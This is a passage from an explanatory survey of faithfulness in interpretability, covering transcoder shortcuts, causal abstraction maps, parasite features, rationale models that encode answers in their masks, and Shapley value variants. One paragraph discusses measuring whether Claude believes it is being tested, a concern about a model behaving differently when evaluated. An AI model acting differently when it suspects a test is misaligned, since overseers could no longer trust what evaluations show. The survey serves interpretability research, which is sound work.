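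A larger experiment partly supports the concern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active units per token, enough for 10 per layer, but the split among layers was learned in training. The third layer received 13.8 on average, although early layers are easy to reproduce, and the last layer received only 0.9. They call the surplus in the early layers consistent with Lange and colleagues' explanation, and they attribute the shortage at the end to earlier units that write to the last layers. But the number of active units peaked at 14.4 in the sixteenth layer, where the output is hard to reproduce, so the first layer did not dominate as it had in GPT-2 small.

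Zhuo and colleagues judged their method by how accurately it reproduced each layer's output and by how much of a traced circuit ran through its units instead of through unexplained error. The method did better than the alternatives on both measures. But neither measure would detect a shortcut, and a successful shortcut could improve the scores.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalising a unit's outgoing weights separately for each layer, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers would be 9 instead of 3. One reader of their work had already tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the active units were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let each unit write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones, such as the one in the XOR network.

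### A unit that memorises one input

Olah's experiment shows that a transcoder can go wrong even when it replaces only one layer. The original layer takes a list of numbers and computes the absolute value of each, which two ReLU neurons per number can do exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If x is −0.4, for instance, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Olah trained transcoders on lists whose entries were either 0 or random numbers between −1 and 1, and the transcoders readily learned this solution.

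Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear over and over in the training data. Even when p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a unit that responded to p as a whole and produced p as its output. The unit's contribution has the form

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b),

where λ and b are constants. The units that normally handle the first three numbers changed so that they were no longer active on p. The original layer treats p like any other list, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original had not.

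Sparsity again explains the result, because on p the exact solution needs three active units and the memorised solution needs only one. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of how often p appeared and how strongly training favoured sparsity, so memorisation required both.

The memorised unit gives the right answer for the wrong reason. We can see this by changing p slightly. Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. On p itself, the unit's value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the first three outputs are all 1, as they should be. If the first number falls to 0.9, the original layer lowers only the first output, but the unit's value falls to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs.

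A layer's *Jacobian* is the table of these sensitivities, listing how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. Olah therefore added a penalty to the training,

‖J_original − J_transcoder‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The full calculation would be very expensive for a large network, but comparing the effects of changes in random directions gives the right value on average. With this penalty the memorised unit disappeared, although the units for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

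The same comparison would detect the XOR lookup table. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a small increase in g raises i by the same amount in the original network but does not change i in the cross-layer transcoder.

Olah describes two problems with the remedy. A transcoder can manipulate its Jacobian by using units with large weights that are barely active, which supply the right sensitivities while hardly reducing sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. Its Jacobian then includes side effects of this sharing, which a good explanation should leave out. Olah presents all of this as very preliminary, and suspects that mechanistic faithfulness is in practice a matter of degree.

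### Tests on trained transcoders

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how similar the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 4B were to those of the original layers. On their scale, 1 means that the two Jacobians are proportional and 0 means that they are unrelated. The transcoders scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from units that closely copied single neurons in the original model. Those units alone scored about as well as the full transcoders, while the remaining units scored only about 0.05.

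Because of the side effects that Olah describes, a score of 0.3 does not mean that the transcoder is 30% faithful. The gap between the two groups of units is more informative. Many researchers use transcoders because they expect to find readable units that no single neuron provides, and those units match the layer's local behaviour worst. These units were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point.

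Shabalin and Piotrowski also briefly examined two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a unit wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the original computation. This is weaker evidence than the XOR experiment, because a real step in the computation could involve many neurons and resemble none of them.

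A Jacobian describes only the effects of very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test faithfulness under larger interventions. Anthropic's researchers had tested this for their own cross-layer transcoders by making the same change inside the original model and the replacement model and comparing the effects. The effects were fairly close one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. A circuit traced in the replacement model may therefore predict a change's effects well at the next layer but poorly many layers later.

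Tracing circuits through a model's own neurons avoids relying on a substitute that may have a different mechanism. Researchers had mostly given up on this because single neurons are hard to interpret, but Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They report that neurons are as sparse a basis as the units of sparse autoencoders, so the circuits need not be unmanageably large. Interpretation remains a problem, since Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were harder to interpret than transcoder units over their full range of activity, though about as easy when strongly active. A circuit made of real neurons can also leave out part of the mechanism, as Wang and colleagues' cruder circuit left out the backup heads.

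### Whether a hidden difference matters

A reader's suggestion prompted Lange's multiplication example. The lookup table and the XOR network agree on all 16 inputs, so the reader asked to see other inputs on which they disagree, such as numbers other than 1 and −1.

It is easy to find inputs for which the transcoder and the original network might give different outputs. If a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1, then e is 2 and the original network outputs 1, even though c and d are equal. We can predict this from the equations of the five neurons, but nothing in the transcoder's training required its lookup table to give the same output.

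Lange thought the test was worth doing but would not define faithfulness by it, because of the multiplication example. The reader answered that Lange's definition was as good as any, but that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it made a circuit wrongly predict the model's behavior on unusual inputs. Another reader asked why the circuit should matter when a single layer could do the whole task perfectly. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to teach us how the original model solved the task, not just reproduce its outputs.

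Even on ordinary inputs, the difference does matter to anyone who wants to modify the XOR network. According to the lookup table, g and h have no effect on the output, so an engineer who wanted a smaller network might delete them. The network would then output 0 for all 16 inputs.

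## The view that an explanation must match the representations

The XOR network's algorithm is to compute a XOR b and c XOR d and then combine the results. To make the network treat a XOR b as true, an engineer has to know this algorithm and also know that the sum e + f holds the result of a XOR b. An engineer who thought that g + h held it would describe the steps correctly but change the wrong neurons.

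On the representational view, an explanation must specify where the network holds each quantity and in what form. The form matters because a search for the wrong one can miss the quantity. For example, if a pupil multiplies by repeated addition in binary, the running total 46 appears on the page as 101110, and a teacher looking for decimal digits might conclude that the pupil skipped the step.

Some definitions of causal abstraction don't settle whether an explanation matches the network's representations. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a simple model and a network can agree exactly under matching interventions, but that this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. The alignment map has to supply that information, so much of the dispute is about which maps to allow.

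### What counts as a representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) set out criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, there are three:

- Information: the activations correlate with the property, so that a *probe* (a small model trained on the activations) can predict it.
- Use: the network relies on this information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
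- Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong. Researchers can insert activations from another input and make the network behave as if the property were present when it is absent.

In the XOR network, e + f meets all three criteria. It is 1 exactly when a and b differ. Setting e and f to 0 makes the output 0 for every input, and setting e to 1 when a and b are equal makes the network behave as if they differed. A neuron that copied a but had no outgoing connections would meet only the information criterion. A probe would still read a from it perfectly, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses that information.

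The misrepresentation criterion is hard to reconcile with a strict standard of faithfulness. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network that compares pairs of objects and wrongly treats one particular pair as the same. We would naturally say it misrepresents that pair. But we could also explain the network using a model with a variable that means "the same, or this particular pair". That model fits the network perfectly, and under it the network makes no mistake. To say that a network misrepresents something, we apparently have to prefer a simpler explanation that fits slightly less well.

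### Finding a variable with a rotation

In the XOR network, each variable has its own neurons. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons and use each neuron for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that computes "x₁ AND x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons:

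h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive number means "true". The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose our explanation is that h₁ holds x₁ and h₂ holds x₂. We can test this by copying h₁ from a source input where x₁ is 1 into a base input where x₁ is 0.

| | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
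| Source input (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Base input, with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| Base input, with y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

If h₁ held x₁, the output after the swap would be positive, because both inputs would now count as 1. The output stays negative, so the explanation is wrong about where the network holds x₁. The last row uses a different coordinate, y₁ = h₁ cos 20° + h₂ sin 20°, which we get by rotating the activations back by 20°. It equals x₁, and swapping it gives the right answer. The network holds its two inputs separately, but along directions that don't match any single neuron.

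*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically. Researchers choose a simple causal model and decide how many coordinates to give each of its variables. The method then runs the network on a base and a source input, rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It compares the output with the simple model's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. After many repetitions, researchers measure the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps on new inputs where the network gives the predicted output.

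Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both unmatched. A rotation gave 100% accuracy for a simple model that first compares the objects within each pair.

They also got 100% on a language task, but there the explanation was wrong about the representation. A language model had to decide whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search found a variable that behaved exactly like "the first word entails the second". But this variable could be split into two parts, each identifying one of the words, so the model was storing the words themselves and not yet the relation between them. The variable in the network that compared pairs could not be split this way. Checking only the effects of swapping the variable would not have revealed this difference.

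### Any algorithm in any network

Distributed alignment search trains its map on the answers that the simple model gives, so a sufficiently flexible map might supply the algorithm itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. They allow the alignment map φ to be any invertible function of a layer's activations. A swap then produces

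new activation = φ⁻¹( φ(base) with some coordinates copied from φ(source) ).

A rotation is one possible φ, but so is a function that bends and scrambles the activations in arbitrarily complicated ways. Their theorem has five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
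4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that use values computed from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable for ordinary networks. They prove that, if we ignore rounding, transformers (the usual design for language models) almost surely meet the second condition before training.

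Roughly, the theorem works because an activation identifies the input it came from. The map can therefore calculate the value that any algorithm would give to each of its variables on that input. After a swap, it can calculate the algorithm's new output and select an activation that makes the network produce it. The map is like a translator who reads a pupil's long multiplication and reports it as repeated addition. If we change one of the reported running totals, the translator works out the new answer and alters the pupil's page to match. Every test would then support the claim that the pupil used repeated addition, although only the translator did.

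Sutter and colleagues also checked whether training could find such maps. They repeated the experiment with pairs of objects on a small three-layer network. Accuracy with rotations fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer holds the variables there in a simple form. Accuracy with a flexible map (a reversible neural network) was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

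Their other experiment used indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the object was named first or second. They tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm with all of them, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

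These results have limits. One algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited capacity, since the network seems to retain the object's identity. More importantly, a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy when tested on another set. It had probably learned facts about particular names rather than a general way of finding the variable.

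### A limit on the encoding

The claim that a network runs a certain algorithm is therefore almost uninformative unless it limits how the network may encode the algorithm's variables. If any invertible map is allowed, the claim is true of nearly every network that solves the task. An experiment can refute the claim if the encoding is limited to single neurons or rotations.

Nobody knows how complex a map to allow. Many researchers allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts along straight directions. Linear maps would miss any variable with a curved encoding. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in an activation's direction and the symbol's position in the activation's size. They knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form, but this may be partly because most searches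 used linear methods.

In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, while linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot justify the inclination formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have been learning part of the task too. Researchers similarly argued earlier about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

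Another option is to write the limit into the definition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does this by defining a network's representation through linear maps that cannot lengthen any activation.

A linear limit is still too weak in some cases. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that uses singular verbs after singular subjects. They add one neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Let u be this neuron's value, −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Let v be the value along a direction that controls the verb, negative for "is" and positive for "are". Both subjects are singular, so v is −1 for both.

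We can instead describe the activations by the coordinates u and v − u, which is a linear change. For "the man", these are −1 and 0. If we copy the first coordinate from "the woman", u becomes 1. The second coordinate stays at 0, so v also becomes 1, and the model writes "are". The model appears to choose its verbs by gender only because the map has tied an unused direction to one that controls the output. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*, and prove that rotations can also produce one, under stricter conditions.

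They found a more realistic case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers could not find this carry variable with a rotation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues added a small linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, and copying the variable then had the predicted effect. But removing those two coordinates from the model lowered its accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing two random coordinates.

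The carry variable meets Harding's criterion of information but appears to fail the criterion of use. The evidence is inconclusive because other parts of a model can compensate for a missing one, as GPT-2's backup heads do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also have no exact definition of when two directions are causally unrelated. They offer conditions they consider sufficient, for example that the directions concern unrelated facts about language.

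### Which maps are admissible?

Geiger, Harding and Icard see the theorem as a new version of an old philosophical argument. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) argued that simple accounts of computation make it trivial for a physical system to run a program, because some mapping between the system's states and the program's always exists. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply that a system implements a computation only relative to a class of admissible transformations, which might contain only linear functions or all invertible ones.

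Their example is a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The circuit computes whether the first pair match, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never stores whether the second pair match, but we can work this out from the other two values. For example, if the answer is "yes" and the first pair match, the second pair must match too. With this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Many people would deny that it really implements this algorithm, partly because the interventions are so indirect. To change the algorithm's value for "the first pair match", we have to replace the rules the circuit uses to compute both of its values.

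Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to accept even unlimited transformations as a minimal account of implementation. From such a mapping we can learn, at least in principle, how to control the system in the algorithm's terms. They think people who object are instead asking whether the algorithm gives a good explanation. For a fixed network on a fixed list of inputs, they see little more to ask for than such a mapping. But people usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after further training.

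Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. If the child first decides whether each pair matches, we would expect the same method to work when arrows replace the faces. This is reasonable only if the child's representation of "the same" extends to arrows. A contrived mapping between the explanation and the child's representations, which covers only the cases we used to build it, gives no reason to expect that. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore look for representations that are native to how a system works. Linear maps are a plausible choice because later parts of a network can easily read what these maps pick out. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped to predict a language model's behaviour on variants of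 a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

The failure of the flexible maps on new names supports this test. But testing on new examples of the same kind is too easy, because the parasite features also worked on held-out prompts. The test also sets no general limit on the maps, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limit to differ between systems and tasks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues similarly advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the encoding is linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

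### When the units are known

According to Olah, a poor choice of units mostly makes an explanation less clear when the tool models a representation, as a sparse autoencoder does, but can make it misleading when the tool models a computation, as a transcoder does.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) complicate this in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each multi-layer perceptron but only eight active at a time. The layer's output is exactly the sum of eight known vectors, one per active neuron. The model learned these vectors in training, but researchers can still use them as the right answer when testing a tool. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Another language model used descriptions of them to predict when they would be active and was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary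 model of similar quality.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each tool the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. For each true vector, they measured its similarity to the closest unit each tool had learned, with 1 meaning the same direction.

| | Average similarity to the true vectors | Error in reproducing the layer's output |
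|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 | 0.038 |

The transcoder's similarity was 52.6% higher, although it had the harder task of predicting the layer's output from its input. The autoencoder received the output itself and only had to break it down. The autoencoder's central assumption, that the output is a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, was also exactly true here. The transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active units or the sparsity method, so its advantage did not depend on copying the layer's exact design.

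On this evidence, a poor choice of units can make an explanation false as well as unclear. The autoencoder's units could be combined into a good copy of the output, but many of them did not correspond to anything the model adds up, so someone who took them for the model's own units would have a false account of its representations. The evidence does not refute Olah's toy experiments, because an average over 8,192 neurons could easily miss a few units that memorise common inputs, and a transcoder for a single layer cannot skip steps between layers.

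The testbed also shows why neurons in ordinary networks are poor units. Korznikov and colleagues trained a conventional layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron combined signals for body parts, expressions of time and other unrelated things.

### The same solution in different forms

Even when researchers know what a network represents, they can disagree about whether two networks have learned the same solution. The best-studied case is small networks trained on modular addition. Many of them represent the numbers as points around a circle, like the hours on a clock face.

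A network with the "clock" circuit adds the two angles, so 3 + 5 gives the point at eight o'clock. So does 9 + 11, because 20 wraps around to 8. A network with the "pizza" circuit averages the two points. The average of 3 and 5 points toward four o'clock, and the average of 9 and 11 points toward ten o'clock. The pizza circuit therefore represents the same sum at two opposite places, and later parts of the network have to give the same answer for both. Researchers who compared these intermediate values concluded that the networks had learned different algorithms, and they also found both circuits in one network.

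*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks use a looser version of this, in which each neuron's activity follows a wave around the circle and is high for a group of possible answers that includes the right one. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other groups, and only the right answer gets strong support from all of them. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions on the circle. After the researchers rescaled the frequencies, neurons from clock, pizza and simpler networks looked much the same.

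The explanation that these networks find the answer by combining overlapping groups can therefore be true of both circuits, but the explanation that a network stores the sum 8 at eight o'clock is true only of the clock circuit. An engineer who wanted to change the stored sum would need to know which circuit the network had.

### Reading out a content

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation directly in English, but Šekrst and Geld use an example to show why such a description does not explain what the activation does. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The second copy of the model may need only the link to apologetic words to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score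 only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether either claim was true.

An intervention can test a claim about what an activation does. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas unit in Claude 3.5 Haiku with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This confirmed that the state named in the explanation affected the answer as described.

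Anthropic's researchers have also measured how much each claim in a description contributes to rebuilding the activation. Removing true claims about the input text worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, so the score depends partly on truth. But removing false claims related to the text worsened it more than removing unrelated ones, which suggests that a false claim can raise the score if it is close to the right topic. The researchers did not test claims about the model's processing, and the rate of invented details stayed about the same during training.

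One objection is that editing a description can change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, researchers changed "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model, whose choices changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld accept that the description identified a state that affects the choice. But they deny that this shows the state is a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs would respond in the same way.

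They propose that descriptions should separate claims about what an activation contains from claims about what it does, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. This will be hardest for the cases that safety researchers care about most. For example, Claude is sometimes described as believing that it is being tested. The measured signal rises as expected when researchers make prompts less realistic and falls when they make them more realistic, but a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way.

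## The view that a claim of faithfulness must name its target

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the demand that explanations be faithful "vague and incomplete". This was partly self-criticism, since most researchers start from Jacovi and Goldberg's own definition, which requires accuracy but doesn't specify what an explanation must be accurate about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* similarly describes the operational details of earlier frameworks as "under-specified".

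On this view, we can't check whether an explanation is faithful until we know what it is meant to describe. In the same way, a road map and a geological map of the same county may both be accurate, but we can't check either until we know what its lines stand for.

### Rationales that are true by construction

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is the select-then-predict model, which consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks out some of the words. The predictor reads only those words and gives the answer. The selector's choice is a *mask*, a list with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. If s(x) is the mask for a text x, the model's answer is

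m(x) = p(s(x) ⊙ x),

where p is the predictor and ⊙ removes the words marked 0.

The selected words are the rationale, and the predictor receives no others, so nobody has to test whether it relied on other words. Researchers therefore called such rationales faithful. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collected seven datasets with rationales marked by people and compared several kinds of model on them. It described select-then-predict models as "inherently faithful", so it measured only how well their rationales agreed with the human ones. A footnote adds that this assumes the two networks are independent.

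The predictor always reads only the selected words, but it may not answer because of what they mean, as most readers will assume. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a simple way for this to happen in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. A hidden classifier reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive. The selector then passes on the first word if the answer is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count them. For "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful", the rationale might be "The" and the answer "positive". The trick would be harder to notice if the selector passed on the three most positive words whenever the hidden classifier's answer was "positive".

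Networks can learn such codes without anyone designing them. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, an existing select-then-predict method, to recognise handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it was right 96% of the time. The selector can convey the digit through the pixel's position, using a different position for each digit, even though the brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also proved that if the input fully determines the answer, and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the solution that training rewards most selects at most one feature.

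A code can also remove an important feature from the rationale. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) describes an imaginary café whose profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. The temperature matters every day, but the selector can replace it with 0 on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm". The rationales for warm days then leave out the temperature, although the model still uses it.

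Jethani and colleagues prevent this by training the predictor first, on randomly chosen sets of features, so that it cannot learn the selector's code. Ellinson and colleagues train both networks together but replace the features the selector removed with values drawn at random from the data, which makes the replacements hard to recognise. They found no leaks in their experiments. To guarantee there are none, the replacement values would have to fit the features the selector kept, and such values are hard to generate.

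### Predicting the decision from the mask

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of such codes in three published text models. Lei and colleagues (2016) and Bastings and colleagues (2019) trained the selector and predictor together, while FRESH (2020) trains the selector before the predictor. For each model, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the model's decision from the mask alone, without seeing any words. The table shows the percentage of decisions this network predicted correctly. A dash means training failed to converge.

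| Task | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Electronics reviews | 50 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| News topics | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Clinical trial results | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| Newsgroup topics | 5 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

The masks were more informative than guessing in every case, though only barely in one. In a related test, Jacovi and Goldberg counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in each rationale. These counts predicted the decision about 1 to 7 percentage points better than the same counts for the full text.

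As Jacovi and Goldberg say, this does not prove that the predictor uses the mask. Masks may also carry information about the answer when the selector has not learned a code. For example, if reviewers tend to save their complaints for the end, the selected words in negative reviews will come later. The FRESH results support this explanation, because its selector is trained before the predictor exists, so training does not push it to develop a code, yet its masks still carried some information about the answer. Random guessing is also a weak comparison if a model gives some answers much more often than others. The experiment does show that the usual guarantee, that the predictor read only the selected words, does not rule out a code.

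A selector can also mislead without using a code. Suppose a model has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. A reviewer enjoys a film about Iranian history but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but passes on only "disappointed" because the predictor is likely to treat that word as negative. The rationale correctly shows what the predictor read, but nobody could learn from it that the answer would have been different if the film had been about Hawaii.

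### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy starts from research on how people explain one another's behaviour. People describe the causes that led to an action, but they also attribute an intention to whoever acted, and they do the same with models. When a model highlights a few words, one reader may assume that it summarised the text before deciding, and another that it decided first and then looked for support. Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation *aligned* if the model behaves the way people assume it does when they see the explanation.

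They list two groups of claims that a reader might take from a highlight. If the highlight is a summary, the model chose the words before deciding, and they contain all the information the decision used. If the highlight is evidence, the model chose the words after deciding, and they are enough to support the decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither, because the selector may already have made the decision internally.

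They therefore propose changing the order to *predict-select-verify*. The predictor reads the full text and gives the model's answer. The selector then picks some words, and a final step checks that the predictor would give the same answer from those words alone. Because the answer comes first, the selector cannot influence it. The model also loses no accuracy. Select-then-predict models often make more errors than models that read the full text, in one case about three times as many.

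The new guarantee is reliable but limited. In the review of the Iranian film, "disappointed" could pass the check, since the predictor may well answer "negative" when it sees only that word. The word would then be enough for the answer, but this would still not reveal the role of "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a single easy word can be poor evidence, and suggest asking why the model gave one answer rather than another. Their example is a news report about a fault in Siemens phones, which a model wrongly classified as technology instead of business. The model chose business when it saw only the body of the report, but adding just the word "Siemens" from the headline changed its answer to technology.

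Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction and to require a selector that people can understand. They also object that Jacovi and Goldberg's procedure runs the model on texts with missing words, where its answers may be arbitrary, although Jacovi and Goldberg tried to reduce this problem by including such texts in the model's training. However, Zheng and colleagues' own experiments suggest that understanding a selector is hard. They replaced single words in film reviews with synonyms and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 34% of these cases in one model and 23% in another. When they asked graduate students who knew machine learning to match selections to the original and altered sentences, the students got 45 out of 80 right, which is close to guessing.

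Aligned faithfulness is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, as long as people decide only what an explanation means and its truth is tested against the model's behaviour. But two groups of readers may interpret the same highlight differently, so an explanation can be aligned for one group and misleading for the other.

### True to the model or true to the data

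Heat maps are ambiguous in a similar way, even when the method is as precise as Shapley values. Computing Shapley values involves adding features one at a time, which requires a model output for cases where some features are still missing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to get this output. *Interventional* Shapley values let the missing features vary without regard to the known ones, while *observational* Shapley values let them vary only as they do in the data among cases with the same known features.

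Take a model that copies one feature and ignores another:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

Suppose both features follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 for the person whose result we want to explain. The table gives the model's expected output when different features are known.

| Known features | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
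| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is missing. In the data, people with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8, so the observational method expects an output of 0.8. The interventional method ignores the correlation and expects 0. The observational Shapley values are therefore

φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0.8) = 0.6,

φ₂ = ½ (0.8 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.4,

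while the interventional values are 1 and 0.

The value 0.4 is wrong as an answer to "What happens to the output if we change x₂ and leave x₁ alone?", because the model never uses x₂. But someone who learns only that x₂ is 1 should raise their estimate of the output from 0 to 0.8, and the observational values reflect this. Interventional values have their own drawback, because they depend on the model's output for combinations of features that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history.

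Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application. For a bank's model, they recommend interventional values. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear model, to predict who would default on loans from an online lender. For each applicant, they then set the highest-ranked features to their average values one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. The test favored interventional values, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change that comes from setting that feature to its average.

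Their other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a linear model that used as few genes as possible. When several genes are strongly correlated, such a model may use one and ignore the rest, including the one that affects the response. Observational values spread credit across correlated genes, and ranking by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. A biologist would reasonably prefer this ranking as an account of the biology, though not as an account of the model. Interventional values worked about as well when the model was trained with a different method that spreads weight across correlated genes, and this approach took seconds instead of six hours.

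Even people interested in the model may sometimes want observational values. For example, if a lender removes a sensitive feature from a model, the model may still rely on features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues point out that observational values can give credit to the removed feature and so help reveal the problem, though simpler correlation checks can reveal it too.

### Two tests with opposite rankings

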